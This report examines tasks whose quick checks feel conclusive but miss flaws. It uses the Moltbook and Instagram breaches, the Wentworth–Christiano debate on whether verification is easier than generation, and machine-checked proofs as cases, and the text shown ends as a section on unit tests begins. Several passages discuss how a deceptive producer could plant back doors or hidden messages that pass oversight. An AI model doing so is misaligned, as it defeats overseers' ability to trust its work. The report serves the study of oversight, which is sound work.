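# Tasks that look easy to verify but are not, and what they mean for overseeing AI

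## What it means for a task to look easy to check

Verifying an AI system's output means finding out whether it is right. Verification has become more important because AI systems now produce code, translations, summaries and research faster than people can examine them, and because many proposals for controlling these systems rely on a person or another program to judge their work. Some outputs take seconds to check, and some take years. Others seem to take seconds, but a quick look reveals much less about whether they are right than people think.

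One example is Moltbook, a social network that drew wide attention in January 2026. Its users were supposed to be AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision. Its founder said publicly that AI had built the site from his ideas and that he had not written a line of the code. Visitors saw a site that worked, where posts appeared and votes counted, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was among its admirers. *Hacking Moltbook*, an account by the security company Wiz, reports that its researchers read the code that every visitor's browser downloads and within minutes found a key to the site's database. Such a key is harmless when the database also has rules about who may read which rows. Moltbook's database had no such rules, so anyone with the key could read 1.5 million agents' login credentials, 35,000 email addresses and all the private messages, and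 could rewrite other people's posts.

The repair took several rounds. Wiz reported the hole at 22:06 on 31 January, and by 00:13 the Moltbook team had made two fixes. At 00:31 Wiz found that outsiders could still edit any post. The team blocked that too, and six minutes later Wiz found more open tables, one of them with 29,000 further email addresses. Fortune (2026) quotes Wiz's Gal Nagli as saying that the company had found the same exposure in many other AI-written applications.

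### Terms

The *target property* is what the person wants to be true of the output. Moltbook's founder presumably wanted, among other things, to keep strangers from reading private messages. A *quick check* is the short test people use in practice, which for Moltbook meant opening the site and clicking around. A *full check* is a test good enough to settle whether the output has the target property, however much work it takes. For Moltbook, that would require, at a minimum, trying to read and write every table in the database without logging in. Many checks compare the output with a *reference*, such as the source text for a translation, the original document for a summary, a correct answer for an exam question, or a list of who may see what for a website.

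The remaining terms are rates that apply to a batch of outputs. The *error rate*, *e*, is the share of outputs that lack the target property before any checking. The *miss rate*, *m*, is the share of wrong outputs that a check accepts. The *false rejection rate*, *f*, is the share of right outputs that it rejects. A full check has *m* and *f* at or very near zero. A check that takes little effort can have any value of *m* and *f*, and nobody can tell those values from how quick or convincing the check is.

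### Easy, known to be hard, and deceptively easy

A task is truly easy to check when the quick test is also a full check. Anyone can confirm a finished Sudoku by looking along the rows, columns and boxes. The mathematician John D. Cook gives more examples in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. One can check a claimed pair of prime factors by multiplying them, and a solution to a differential equation by substituting it into the equation. Some optimisation methods produce a certificate along with the answer, so a phone can confirm a result that a much larger computer found. But Cook notes that showing a problem has no solution is usually harder than showing it has one, because it is difficult to know when one has looked hard enough.

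Other tasks are known to be hard to check. For example, no quick test can show whether a new diet will improve people's health over the years. This group may shrink, since a task may look unverifiable today partly because of the limits of current models, as *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* points out.

The tasks that matter most in this report look easier to check than they are. People can test the result quickly, and the test feels conclusive enough that they mistake it for a full check.

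People disagree about whether code is easy to verify. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists coding among the easy tasks because one can compile and run the code, and adds that many automatic tests can verify larger systems "to an extent". *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) lists code among the hard cases, since writing it may be fairly simple, while showing that it has no security holes can require a full audit or exhaustive formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Both are right because they consider different properties. It is easy to check whether code returns the expected answer on a given input, but hard to check whether it is secure. The difference matters when someone needs a secure program but checks only that it runs.

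*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues that dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify is like dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. This seems a fair objection to lumping all the hard tasks together. The distinction here is narrower than difficulty and depends on whether the person checking is right about how much the check can show.

### Why being wrongly sure is worse than being unsure

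A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, distinguishes two kinds of hard-to-verify output. Sometimes the checker is unsure, and can therefore reject the work or ask for an explanation, and sometimes the checker is sure but has overlooked something. The commenter considers only the second kind risky.

An unsure checker can reject whatever looks doubtful, which lowers the miss rate but raises the false rejection rate, or can do a fuller check. A checker who is wrongly sure does neither, so errors get through at the quick check's full miss rate and nobody looks for them afterwards. A single error on a task known to be hard may well do more damage, but somebody has usually planned for that possibility with a trial period or a second opinion.

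The same commenter thinks that false certainty is rare with a good reviewer, who will ask for a simpler version when code is too hard to follow, and that a system designed to tolerate errors can survive the bugs that slip by. The second point is sound where the design really does tolerate errors. The first depends on the reviewer noticing that the code is hard to follow, and *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* gives reasons to doubt that they will. Reviewers judge whether they understand a change partly by how easy it feels to read, so when code reads smoothly they have no reason to ask for a simpler version, even if they have misunderstood it. Psychologists have also described an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand a mechanism far more precisely than they do.

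Wentworth thinks the problem is normal outside software. He writes that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it deeply, it would usually turn out to be bad in some way that he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Since buyers do not notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Another commenter, by contrast, reports that learning more about popular products mostly turns up clever features they had missed, and that a buyer with limited time does well enough. Someone replying in the thread concedes that settling the question would take deep research into many different things.

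### How many errors get through

Suppose a check sorts a batch of outputs into accepted and rejected. A fraction *e·m* of the whole batch is wrong and accepted anyway. A fraction (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) is right and accepted. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is therefore

*e·m* / (*e·m* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*))

Medicine has long used the same arithmetic for screening tests, with disease in place of error. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for negative predictive value, the probability that someone who tests negative is healthy. The expression above is one minus that value.

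In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 outputs, 20% are wrong, and a check misses 40% of the wrong ones but accepts every correct one.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Right | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Of the 880 accepted outputs, 80 (9.1%) are wrong. But the checker sees only the bottom row of the table and believes that the check catches every error. From the 120 rejections, they estimate an error rate of 12% when it is 20%, and they assume that all 880 accepted outputs are correct.

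The more errors a checker misses, the better the work looks. If 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the checker misses 80% of the errors, it rejects only 40 outputs. The error rate then appears to be 4%, but 160 of the 960 accepted outputs (16.7%) are wrong. This probably affects how much people rely on the AI afterwards, because they can only react to errors they notice. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues planted errors in AI-generated diagrams at rates of 10%, 30% or 50% in an experiment with 577 people, and confirmed that those who observed more errors used the AI less.

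Even a rejection count that matches the true number of errors doesn't help much. If the check in the table also rejected 10% of the right outputs, it would reject 200 in all, the same as the number of errors, but 80 of the 800 it accepted would still be wrong. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong also depends on how often the person or system that produced them makes errors. With the original check, that share is 2.1% if the error rate is 5%, and 28.6% if it is 50%.

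A checker who knows the two rates of the check can work backwards to the true error rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* sets out the method, which epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect tests. If *r* is the share of outputs rejected, then

*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

and here 0.12 / 0.6 gives back the true 20%. The estimate breaks down when the check rejects right and wrong outputs equally often, since the denominator is then zero and the rejections carry no information. The practical obstacle is getting hold of *m*. Somebody has to run a full check on outputs that the cheap check accepted, and a person who thinks the cheap check has already settled the matter has no reason to bother.

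### Wei's asymmetry of verification

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, is the best-known statement of the view that many tasks are easy to check. Wei compares the effort of solving a task with the effort of verifying a solution, and sorts examples by which takes more effort and by how much.

In the easy cases, verifying takes much less effort than solving. He lists Sudoku, crosswords, the code that runs a website like Instagram, and BrowseComp, a set of test questions whose answers may take hundreds of web pages to find but can often be confirmed with a direct search. In the even cases, such as the sum of two 900-digit numbers or a data-processing program someone else wrote, verifying takes about as long as solving. In the hard cases, verifying takes longer. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose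 a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

Wei adds that people can improve the ratio by doing some of the work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and test cases with "ample coverage" remove the need to read a program line by line. A list of famous Dutch footballers helps only a little in checking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", because a name missing from the list might still be correct. In the terms above, each of these aids is a reference, and an incomplete reference like the list can produce false rejections.

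From this he draws what he calls verifier's law: the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and the two rise in proportion. He goes on to predict that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. A task counts as verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
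3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions by how good they are.

His evidence is that most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. But he also says that a benchmark failing any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence somewhat, because it means the tests people remember were selected for being easy to verify. His other example, AlphaEvolve, is stronger. This Google system repeatedly proposes solutions and keeps those that score well, on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons. Geometry determines the score, so a quick check of the solution is also a full check.

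Low noise is the only one of the five conditions that one has to establish by comparing the check's results with those of a full check. One can establish the other four by asking people whether they agree, timing the check and looking at the scores it gives. So a check can be fast, widely accepted and easy to run a million times, but still have a high miss rate that nobody has measured.

### Can any layperson tell whether Instagram works?

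Wei writes that Instagram takes a team of engineers many years to build, but that any layperson can quickly verify whether the site is working properly. This is true of many of the site's functions. A visitor can see at once whether pages load, whether a photo uploads and appears in the feed, and whether the site rejects a wrong password.

Security is different, as Instagram showed in 2026. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter from Instagram's owner to the attorney general of Nebraska, describes a flaw in an AI-assisted support tool for people locked out of their accounts. A user could ask the tool to email a password reset link. Because of a bug elsewhere in the code, the system did not confirm that the email address belonged to the account, so a stranger could give their own address and receive the link. The stranger could then log in to accounts that lacked two-factor authentication,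 a second proof of identity at login.

*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the attacks began around 17 April and that Meta's letter dates its discovery of the flaw to 31 May. SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* puts the number of people potentially affected at 20,225, an upper bound because some of the resets may have been legitimate. During those six weeks, an honest user who tried the tool with their own registered address would have received a reset link and concluded that the tool worked. Meta's letter even states that it "worked properly and functioned as intended". Exposing the flaw required making a request that the tool should have refused. Hackers made such requests and reportedly sold some of the accounts.

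A suspicious enough visitor could have found that bug from the outside, but some flaws have no visible effect on the site. Canahuati (2019), in *Keeping Passwords Secure*, reported that Facebook had been storing some users' passwords in readable form on its internal systems. A login page behaves the same way whether the company stores the password itself or only a scrambled version. A routine internal security review found the problem, but Facebook underestimated its extent at first. It estimated that tens of thousands of Instagram users were affected, then raised this to millions the following month. The company found no sign that anyone had abused the passwords.

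A visitor also can't check how a system behaves under load. Opening one page shows how the system handles one request at that moment, but little about how it would handle a sudden rush of millions, or whether it has faults that appear only with rare timing. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, traced its October 2025 outage to a latent "race condition", an error that occurs only when separate processes happen to run in an unlucky order. The error left the address record for a major database service empty, and the automatic systems failed to repair it. Before the error occurred, visitors to sites that relied on the service would have seen no sign of the fault.

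The same goes for data loss. In 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed 858 terabytes of officials' work files because the internal storage system that held them, G-Drive, had no backup, according to Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*. An official who opened a file the day before the fire would have found it in its place, but could not have told from that whether a second copy existed.

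Wei could reply that by "working properly" he meant what a visitor would mean, and his example holds for that property. A visitor is also unlikely to judge a working site broken. But an owner who pays a team of engineers for years also wants the accounts to be secure and the photos to survive a fire, and a visitor would miss almost all failures of that kind. Wei asks for test cases with ample coverage in his essay, but he leaves that caution out of the Instagram example.

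### Where cheap checks fall short

An easy check may test only a few cases of a claim about all cases. *The verification asymmetry* (Saghir, 2026) observes that in computer security, one example proves that a bug exists, but no example can prove that "all the bugs are gone." The checker may also lack the reference needed to judge the work, as when someone judges a translation without being able to read the original. Or the reference may be incomplete, as when a program meets every written requirement but nobody wrote down the most important one.

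When checking relies on sampling, more effort helps, at least up to a point, because the checker can try more cases, but it does not help a checker who lacks the reference. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of this. In some tasks, the visible input determines the right output. In others, the right output also depends on further context, and a checker who has that context can still verify the answer. If the input and context together still leave the right output undetermined, no deterministic verifier, meaning one that always gives the same verdict on the same case, can be perfectly accurate. According to the paper, a verifier can allow for several acceptable answers, as long as the input and any further context determine which answers those are.

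Checkers often lack a reference to compare an answer with because they lack the relevant knowledge. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models checking solutions, found that Sudoku was easier to verify than to solve, whereas checking a recalled fact took essentially the same knowledge as recalling it. People face a similar limit. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations of a model's inner workings reduce *overreliance*, which means accepting the model's wrong advice. In an online experiment with 200 participants, the explanations helped on easy decisions, where people could readily tell the answer themselves. The benefit faded as decisions got harder, and on the hardest ones the explanations may even have increased overreliance.

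An incomplete reference is harder to notice, because the checker does have something to compare the output with. Wentworth gives the example of a contractor who delivers a large piece of C code. Formal verification tools can in principle show that the code does what the customer wants and has no security holes. But the customer first has to express what they want in the tool's language. Wentworth reckons this is at least as much work as writing the code, and customers often don't understand what they want well enough to do it. Even then, he expects that someone good at software security would be very suspicious of the verifier's assumptions.

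## Is checking work easier than producing it?

Many people would say that it is. The most precise argument for this comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take:

1. For every problem in a class called NP, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly.
2. Most experts believe that computers cannot solve all of these problems quickly.
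3. So for some problems, checking a solution is easier than producing one.
4. So checking work is generally easier than producing it.
5. So people can oversee work that they could not do themselves.

The third step follows from the first two. Most of the dispute is about the fourth and fifth.

### P and NP

Complexity theory deals mainly with decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions about the members of some large set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of whether a number is prime. A problem belongs to the class P if some program answers it correctly for every input in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Computer scientists call this solving the problem "quickly", although the definition also includes programs that take *n*¹⁰⁰ steps, which would be too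 slow to be useful.

NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. Suppose someone has a list of 100 long numbers and wants to know whether some selection of them adds up to exactly a given total. If the answer is yes, a selection that works is the certificate, and anyone can check it with at most 99 additions. Finding one may take far longer. A computer testing a billion selections per second would need about 40 trillion years to try all 1.3 × 10³⁰ of them. Cleverer methods are much faster, but in the worst cases the time needed by every known method still grows exponentially with the length of the list.

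In symbols, a problem is in NP if there is a fast checking program *V* such that the answer for an input *x* is "yes" exactly when

there is a short certificate *w* for which *V*(*x*, *w*) accepts.

The definition doesn't require a certificate when the answer is "no". If no selection adds up to the total, there may be no short proof of that. Problems where every "no" has a certificate that can be checked quickly form a separate class, co-NP.

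Every problem in P is also in NP, since a program that can solve a problem quickly can check an answer by solving it again. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. According to *our thoughts on pnp* (2020), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch has polled experts three times since 2002 and found about 80% support for P ≠ NP, with more among people who have worked on the question longer. Donald Knuth, one of the field's founders, takes seriously the possibility that P = NP. If P = NP, the third step of the argument would lose its support, but most critics of the argument accept that P ≠ NP and object on other grounds.

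### A program that halts

John Wentworth makes the main objection in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The third step therefore applies only to problems whose solutions are easy to check, and the fourth extends it to all other problems without a stated reason.

Checking work can be harder than producing it. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running, since it only has to print one word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose that a program *H* could. Someone could then write a program *D* that reads the text of a program, uses *H* to predict whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite, looping forever if *H* predicts a halt and halting if *H* predicts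 a loop. When *D* is given its own text, it does the opposite of what *H* predicts, so *H* is wrong about *D*.

Even a short program can be very hard to check. A student could take a few minutes to write one that tries all positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* greater than 2, and stops if it finds that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. Knowing whether the program will ever stop requires knowing whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

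Several commenters replied that Wentworth's comparison is lopsided, because the producer needs only one program that halts, whereas Turing's result is about a checker that has to handle every program. Many programs are easy to check. For instance, a program without loops or recursion (parts that call themselves) always halts.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and Wentworth's main opponent in this debate, makes the point with a pile of sand. If someone asks for a pile more than six inches tall, the producer can make one twelve inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to check, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a customer who asks for a program that halts and gets one they can't understand can reject it and ask for a clearer one.

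In this report's terms, Christiano accepts a high false rejection rate in exchange for a low miss rate. This does little harm if the producer can easily supply something clear that does the same job. Web developers often work this way, as another commenter notes. Writing harmless HTML, the code that makes up web pages, is easy, but verifying that someone else's HTML is harmless is hard, so many sites make users write in a simpler format that cannot do much damage. Rejecting unclear work does more harm when the best solution is complicated.

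Wentworth answers that asking again works badly against an adversary. Someone who wants to deceive the customer will look for work that fools both the customer and the customer's test, and such work will not look borderline. Christiano grants that a subtle trick could make a program that halts look as if it obviously never does, but he would expect to see the trick once somebody pointed it out.

They also disagree about what everyday experience shows. Christiano thinks people believe checking is easier because they see it all the time. He says that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth replies that these checks are easy only because nobody expects them to catch everything. If reviewers faced a death sentence for missing an error, he writes, almost nobody would consider themselves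 competent to review. Christiano answers that if authors faced the same penalty for errors, nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI. Whether it is enough surely depends on how much damage a missed error can do and on whether whoever made it can try again.

### Asking for the proof as well

Another commenter argues that Wentworth misreads the theory. P and NP classify problems, and one problem can have many proof systems, meaning rules for what counts as a proof and how to check it. Wentworth holds the proof system fixed. If people may instead choose any valid system, and some algorithm *A* finds a proof whenever one exists, they can define a new system in which the proof is blank and checking it means running *A*. Checking in the new system is then no harder than producing a proof was in the old one.

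This is correct, but it gives little support to the fifth step of the argument. The checker in the new system redoes the producer's work, so the method doesn't help a person who could not have done that work. It also concerns an algorithm that answers the question for every input, whereas Wentworth's producer picks one program that suits them and doesn't answer a question.

A more practical reply is that the producer should have to supply the evidence. One commenter thinks the halting example goes wrong because the producer hands over a program without any argument that it halts. The customer can demand a proof and reject any that is too hard to follow. Another commenter observes that "verification" can mean checking a program directly or checking a proof about it. No general method can tell whether a program computes a given function, but checking a purported proof that it does is easy.

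A third commenter's example shows that a task can be nearly impossible or very easy to check, depending on what the producer provides along with the answer. Anyone can multiply two large primes. Someone who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, which could be beyond any ordinary computer if the primes have hundreds of digits. But if the person who multiplied the primes hands them over, the checker has to do only one multiplication and two fast tests for primality.

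Many real tasks have no such certificate. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth imagines a project that succeeds only if all 100 of its workers do their parts correctly. If the project fails, a worker can't tell from the failure alone whether their own part was good, and tracing the cause could be a large and expensive project of its own.

### Finding one flaw and ruling out all of them

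Christiano also argues that confirming a flaw can be easier than finding it. It may be extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole, he writes, but it is usually easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. This would matter a great deal if other AI systems searched for flaws and people only had to judge what they found.

Suppose a contractor plants a back door in a login program, so that anyone who types a particular 16-character string gets in. About 4 × 10³¹ strings of that length can be typed on an ordinary keyboard. A tester who tried a billion of them at random would have about one chance in 4 × 10²² of finding the right one. But if someone reveals the string, the owner can confirm the back door with a single login.

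The owner now knows that

there is an input *x* that lets a stranger in.

What they wanted to know is whether, once they have removed the back door,

for every input *x*, the program keeps strangers out.

The login shows that the program has a back door, but not that it has only one, since a contractor who planted one may have planted two. Christiano himself points out that an attacker can put all their effort into hiding one flaw, while a defender has to check the whole program. One commenter notes that the question of whether a plan contains a hidden message is closer to co-NP than to NP, because someone can prove there is a message by pointing to it, but has nothing to point to if there is none.

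Another commenter argues to Christiano that if an AI reports a problem, the owner fixes it, and the AI then reports another, this loop never gives the owner grounds to believe that the code does exactly what they want. Moltbook's night of repairs followed a similar pattern.

This seems right, but the loop still has value. Removing real flaws makes a program better, and if a search that reliably finds planted flaws finds no others, that is evidence that few are left. The strength of that evidence depends on the search's miss rate. If one searcher misses 10% of flaws, adding a second with the same miss rate but independent errors would reduce that to 1%, while adding one that misses the same flaws would leave it at 10%.

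Christiano asked for examples of flaws that laypeople cannot recognise even when someone points them out. He had looked at some entries in the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that does something malicious, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once they were shown it. Wentworth thinks the lack of examples is very weak evidence that such flaws are rare, since people would mostly fail to notice them even if they were common. He cites the unreliability of juries as a sign that jurors cannot always tell when one lawyer has exposed an error in another's case. A commenter objects that juries may be unreliable for other reasons, such as ignoring the official criteria. Christiano also argues that someone who claims to have found a security hole in software can demonstrate it by breaking in, even if nobody follows their reasoning.

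A case from mathematics fits both views. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood produced a map on which Kempe's method fails. Anyone who could follow the proof could then easily confirm the flaw by applying the method to Heawood's map, as Christiano would expect. But until Heawood produced that map, experts had been wrongly sure that the proof was correct.

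### The air conditioner dispute

In 2022 the two men also argued about an air conditioner. Wentworth had searched Amazon for air conditioners and sorted the results by customer rating. The first new one was a portable unit with a single hose to the window. It had 4.7 stars out of 5, and only four of its 104 reviews gave it one star. Wentworth thought it had a serious design fault that its buyers had missed.

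Wentworth's *Preregistration* (2022) explains the physics of portable air conditioners. A two-hose unit draws in outdoor air through one hose, heats it with the warmth it removes from the room, and blows it out through the other. A single-hose unit heats air from the room instead and blows it out of the window. This slightly lowers the pressure in the room, so warm outdoor air leaks in through gaps elsewhere in the house. The owner feels the cool air in front of the machine and concludes that it works. Few would think to blame the machine for warm air coming in somewhere else.

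Christiano agreed that the leak exists but thought it fairly small. The exhaust is much hotter than the outdoor air, so the machine still removes more heat than it lets in. Each unit of air that leaves carries out heat in proportion to the difference between exhaust and indoor temperature, and each unit that replaces it brings in heat in proportion to the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature. The fraction of the cooling lost is therefore roughly

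(outdoor − indoor) / (exhaust − indoor)

This comes to 20% with 90°F outdoors, 80°F indoors and Christiano's guess of 130°F for the exhaust. His overall estimate was 25–30%, which seemed to fit the official US efficiency ratings. The review site Wirecutter had also run the same machine with one hose and with two and found little difference.

Wentworth then looked into how these expert checks worked and found that neither was a good measure of how cool the room gets on a hot day, which was what he cared about. Wirecutter had measured the temperature only within six feet of the machine, where a leak elsewhere would hardly show. The official rating gave 80% of its weight to conditions in which the outdoor air was only slightly warmer than the indoor air, so a leak did little harm.

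So he planned an experiment and published the plan and both predictions in advance. He owned a single-hose unit with two separate air intakes, so he could attach a second hose made of cardboard. He would run the unit with one hose and with two on a hot day, wait for the temperature to settle, and compare how much cooler the room was than the outdoors. He was about 90% confident that the second hose would increase this difference by at least 50%, and his median guess was that the difference would double. Christiano's estimate implied an increase of 33–43%.

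*Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) gives the outcome, with outdoor temperatures mostly between 85°F and 88°F:

| Fan setting | Cooler than outdoors, one hose | Cooler than outdoors, two hoses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.6°F (11.4°C) | 22.7°F (12.6°C) | 10% |
| High | 18.7°F (10.4°C) | 22.2°F (12.3°C) | 19% |

Both predictions were far too high, and a control test suggests why. With the machine off for an hour, the room was still 13.1°F (7.3°C) cooler than the outdoors, probably because cooler rooms next door kept it cool or because it warmed very slowly. More than half of the temperature difference Wentworth was measuring did not come from the air conditioner, which made the second hose's effect look small.

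He then ran an analysis he had not planned, and warned readers to be suspicious of it for that reason. Compared with the room's temperature in the control test, the machine on high fan cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two, about twice as much. The exhaust was also much cooler than Christiano had guessed, at 98–100°F with one hose. With the measured temperatures, Christiano's formula predicted that a second hose would increase cooling by 75% to 180%. On this reading, Wentworth's guess of a doubling was right after all.

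But the result depends heavily on the correction. Subtracting the control test's 13.1°F from each figure in the table instead gives an increase of 63% on high fan and 28% on low. Wentworth's method makes sense if neighbouring rooms determine the room's temperature, which he thought likely but wasn't sure of. One control test, run in the evening when it was cooler outside, can't really settle the question.

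Christiano kept to his estimate at first. He found that he had overestimated the exhaust temperature and overlooked that some of the air leaving through the hose would have leaked out of the house anyway, but these two errors cancelled out. Then a discussion of humidity led him to raise his estimate of the loss to 35–40%. If cooling scales as he had assumed, a second hose would increase it by 54–67%, which is above Wentworth's threshold of 50% but well short of a doubling.

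Commenters disagreed about whether the buyers had made a mistake. Wentworth argued that a second hose would add at most $20 to a machine costing $300–500, and that buyers would gladly pay this if they understood the problem. One commenter, who had designed consumer products, answered that the single-hose machine had cooled the room to about 66°F on a hot day, which was all most people would ask of it. Another found that only 3 of the 694 models at a large Dutch online shop had two hoses. In a country with a few hot days a year, efficiency may hardly matter. A third had known about the problem and bought a single-hose unit anyway. Others replied that buyers should still care how much cooling they get for their money, and that a smaller two-hose unit might give them more.

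The episode is decent evidence that customer ratings can miss a sizeable flaw. It is much weaker evidence that products usually have such flaws, because Wentworth picked the example himself. He had said beforehand that this meant a win would prove little about the world in general, but a loss would count against his view.

The example also shows that a full check can take a lot of work, even for a simple machine and a property measurable with a thermometer. Two capable people spent hours on the question, and one ran an experiment, but they still ended up with different numbers. However, Christiano recognised the consideration he had missed once a commenter raised it, which he connects with his view that checking is easier than producing. He also expects his reasoning about AI to contain many similar mistakes, so it is important that somebody is there to point them out.

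### Machine-checked proof

For some work, a quick check can cover every case. For example, a producer can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq, and a program called a proof checker then checks whether each step follows from the rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits AI especially well, because if a language model writes nonsense, the checker will reject it and the model can try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified, so it is almost impossible to get an invalid proof past it, however clever or dishonest the producer is.

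A proof can be much easier to check than to write if a computer does the checking. The first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, by Andrew Wiles, ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote a complete machine-checked proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. People can trust the result without reading them, but someone has to read the statement of the theorem, which fits on one line, and make sure that its symbols have their usual meanings.

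Statements about software are seldom that short, and it is easy to get them wrong. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and writes this requirement:

for every list *L*, the program's output is in increasing order.

A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list has no numbers out of order. The proof would be valid even though the program is useless. The requirement should also have included the condition that the output contains exactly the same numbers as *L*. The omission is easy to spot here, but a real specification may run to many pages of definitions.

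The largest effort so far to prove properties of everyday software avoids some of this difficulty by starting from existing requirements. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), from Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Such work used to take experts years. For example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

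Fuzz tests are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal statements, which Claude then proved in about 180 million lines of Rocq. A fuzz test can show only that a library crashes on some input, or that it did not crash on the inputs tried. The proofs cover every input below 64 MB, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. While working on the proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a flaw in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a memory buffer.

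EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls into a library. For each one, they show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a built-in check that stops the program when something is wrong). The proofs hold for inputs under 64 MB and single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, within a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor.

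The guarantee does not cover larger inputs, other kinds of processor, parts of a library that the fuzz tests never reach, or differences between real hardware and the model. Above all, the proofs do not show that a library gives the right answers. A library that returned the wrong result every time could pass if it never crashed. Such a proof would also have missed the flaw in Instagram's support tool, which sent reset links to strangers without crashing.

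Researchers are already starting to overcome some of these limits. RISC-V is simpler to model than x86, the design in most PCs and servers, but Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. Like the RISC-V proofs, it covers the compiled program rather than the source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. OpenNET also reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, the format's published standard. That proof is about whether the code gives right answers, but before anyone relies on it, someone has to confirm that the formal version of the standard matches the written one.

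A proof checker leaves people with less to check, but it can't easily check what remains. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an engineer at Anthropic who used a couple of short prompts to have an AI model formalise a piece of the company's software, and got 16 sets of bug fixes as a result. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't show that the code is correct. A checked proof covers only its own formal model of the software and its specification, and as proofs get easier to produce, choosing those well becomes the bottleneck.

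*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the company Succinct, describes using Claude to verify the mathematics in a paper on a system called VEIL. The verification took one to two times as long as writing the paper and uncovered a real bug. The team never caught Claude cheating, but the trusted base (the definitions and statements that the checker takes as given) contained mistakes, one of which made a theorem weaker than what the paper claimed. The team found most of the problems only after building a tool to make the formal statements easier for people to review.

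Better tools can help when a paper or published standard specifies what the statement should be. They help less when the person has never worked out what they want. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth imagines shopping for a fridge and receiving a mathematical proof that one model is the best for him, judged by his own long-term values. A checker could confirm every step, but he would still be unable to tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right, because he does not understand those values well enough.

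## Code that passes its tests

Programmers check most code by running it on examples. A *unit test* is a short program that runs one piece of the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the answer the programmer expects. A *test suite* is a collection of these tests, and a computer can often run thousands of them in a few minutes. If they all pass, that feels like strong evidence that the code works.

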